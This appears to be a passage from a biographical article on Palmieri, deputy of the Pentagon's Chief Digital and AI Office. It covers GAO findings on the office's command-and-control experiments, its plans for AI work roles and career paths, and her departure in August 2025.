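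The CDAO tested parts of the plan in the Global Information Dominance Experiments, which it ran with the Joint Chiefs of Staff. People from every service branch and several combatant commands took part, as Dietlin reported in *DoD Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office Hosts Global Information Dominance Experiments* (2023). DefenseScoop credits Martell with helping the office produce a first basic version of the command-and-control system.

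GAO's *Defense Command and Control* found that the experiments connected existing systems and showed progress, but that the Pentagon had not shared the results and lessons widely. Another part of the department could therefore repeat a mistake the CDAO had already found. GAO also found that the Pentagon had no common way to tell whether the services' spending was helping the joint plan, and that the services tended to put their own programs first.

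The Pentagon agreed with the recommendation to collect and share lessons. It only partly agreed that it needed a new framework for judging investments, because it expected an existing review process to do this as that process matured. GAO accepted that the process could largely meet the need, but still wanted clear guidance on investments and a way to track progress.

GAO addressed its recommendations to the secretary of defense. Its findings are relevant to Palmieri because she was the office's deputy, but they are not evidence that she made the decisions GAO criticized.

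### The plan for AI staff

Palmieri's most specific public proposals were about staff. In *DOD Focuses on Talent Pipeline, Career Paths to Attract AI Pros*, Clark reports that she described three changes at a defense industry conference in Washington: about ten new work roles for data and AI, a defined career path, and easier movement between government and industry.

The federal government classifies civilian jobs by occupation, such as computer science or financial management. Palmieri said people in the department who were good at data analysis or AI had "no position coded specifically" for them and had to look for jobs under other headings. The work roles were meant to fix this by adding a label for what someone does, whatever the person's occupation.

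A survey by the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center in late 2021 and early 2022 received answers from 93 civilian employees who said they did AI work. More than a quarter were operations researchers, who use mathematics to improve planning and decisions, and the others included computer scientists and meteorologists. The sample was too limited to represent the whole department, but it suggests that searching for AI staff by occupation would miss many of them.

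The center had also interviewed staff from 16 defense organizations in 2021. Eleven of the organizations said they had not begun an AI workforce strategy partly because the Pentagon had not defined the AI workforce. Palmieri's office inherited this problem and some of the research on it.

In September 2022, the Pentagon added five AI work roles to its list of cyber jobs:

- AI and machine learning specialist
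- AI test and evaluation specialist
- AI risk and ethics specialist
- AI adoption specialist
- AI innovation leader

The list also gained six data roles, which would bring the total to 11. This probably explains Palmieri's "approximately 10". The definition of the machine learning specialist role alone includes 21 tasks and 50 statements of knowledge, skills and abilities.

After defining the roles, the Pentagon still had to attach them to positions in its personnel databases, create a qualification program and update its workforce guidance. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found that the department had not assigned responsibility for these steps or set a timeline. The department could not fully identify its AI staff, so it could not forecast how many more it would need.

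The Pentagon partly agreed, but objected that GAO had confused work roles with occupations and had some of the steps in the wrong order. GAO rejected the first objection and said the Pentagon had not explained it, but removed specific examples from its recommendations to give the department more flexibility.

In August 2024, while Palmieri was deputy, the Pentagon promised to code the AI work roles by September 2026 and to finish assigning responsibilities by the end of March 2027. It said it would need more money to carry out the plan fully. By September 2025, a month after she left, the Pentagon had given GAO no further information, and both recommendations were still open. It is unclear whether it met the 2026 deadline.

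The CDAO made more progress in gaining the authority to create a career path. In May 2023, it became responsible for long-term planning for the department's civilian data, analytics and AI staff. The 2024 charter also made it the coordinator for developing this workforce, together with the undersecretary for personnel. These responsibilities clearly went beyond the "advocate" role of 2022, though they don't show that employees had a better career path.

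Palmieri wanted people to be able to enter government, return to industry to learn, and then come back. She argued that federal retirement systems already allowed this and that the department only needed practice. The Pentagon planned pilots to recruit AI staff in fiscal 2024 and 2025, with faster hiring as one measure of success, but GAO reported no results. There is no public evidence that moving between government and industry became easier.

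### Departure

Palmieri left the CDAO in August 2025, after more than three years as deputy. A defense official confirmed her departure but gave no reason. MeriTalk reported that Wade Yamada would become acting principal deputy. He came from the Army G-8, the part of the Army staff that plans spending on programs and equipment.

DefenseScoop called her departure the latest in an "exodus" of senior leaders and technical employees from the office, but did not say how many had left. Plumb had said in December 2024 that the office was almost fully staffed after a six-month hiring push, so much of the staff loss seems to have happened within about eight months. DefenseScoop also reported that Matty's leadership team had not yet presented its plans publicly.

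By September 2026 the office had a new head, Cameron Stanley, and a new principal deputy, Andrew Mapes. CDAO's *Leadership* places several of the other deputies within Research and Engineering, which suggests the office no longer has the independent position it had under the 2024 charter. No reliable source records what Palmieri has done since she left.
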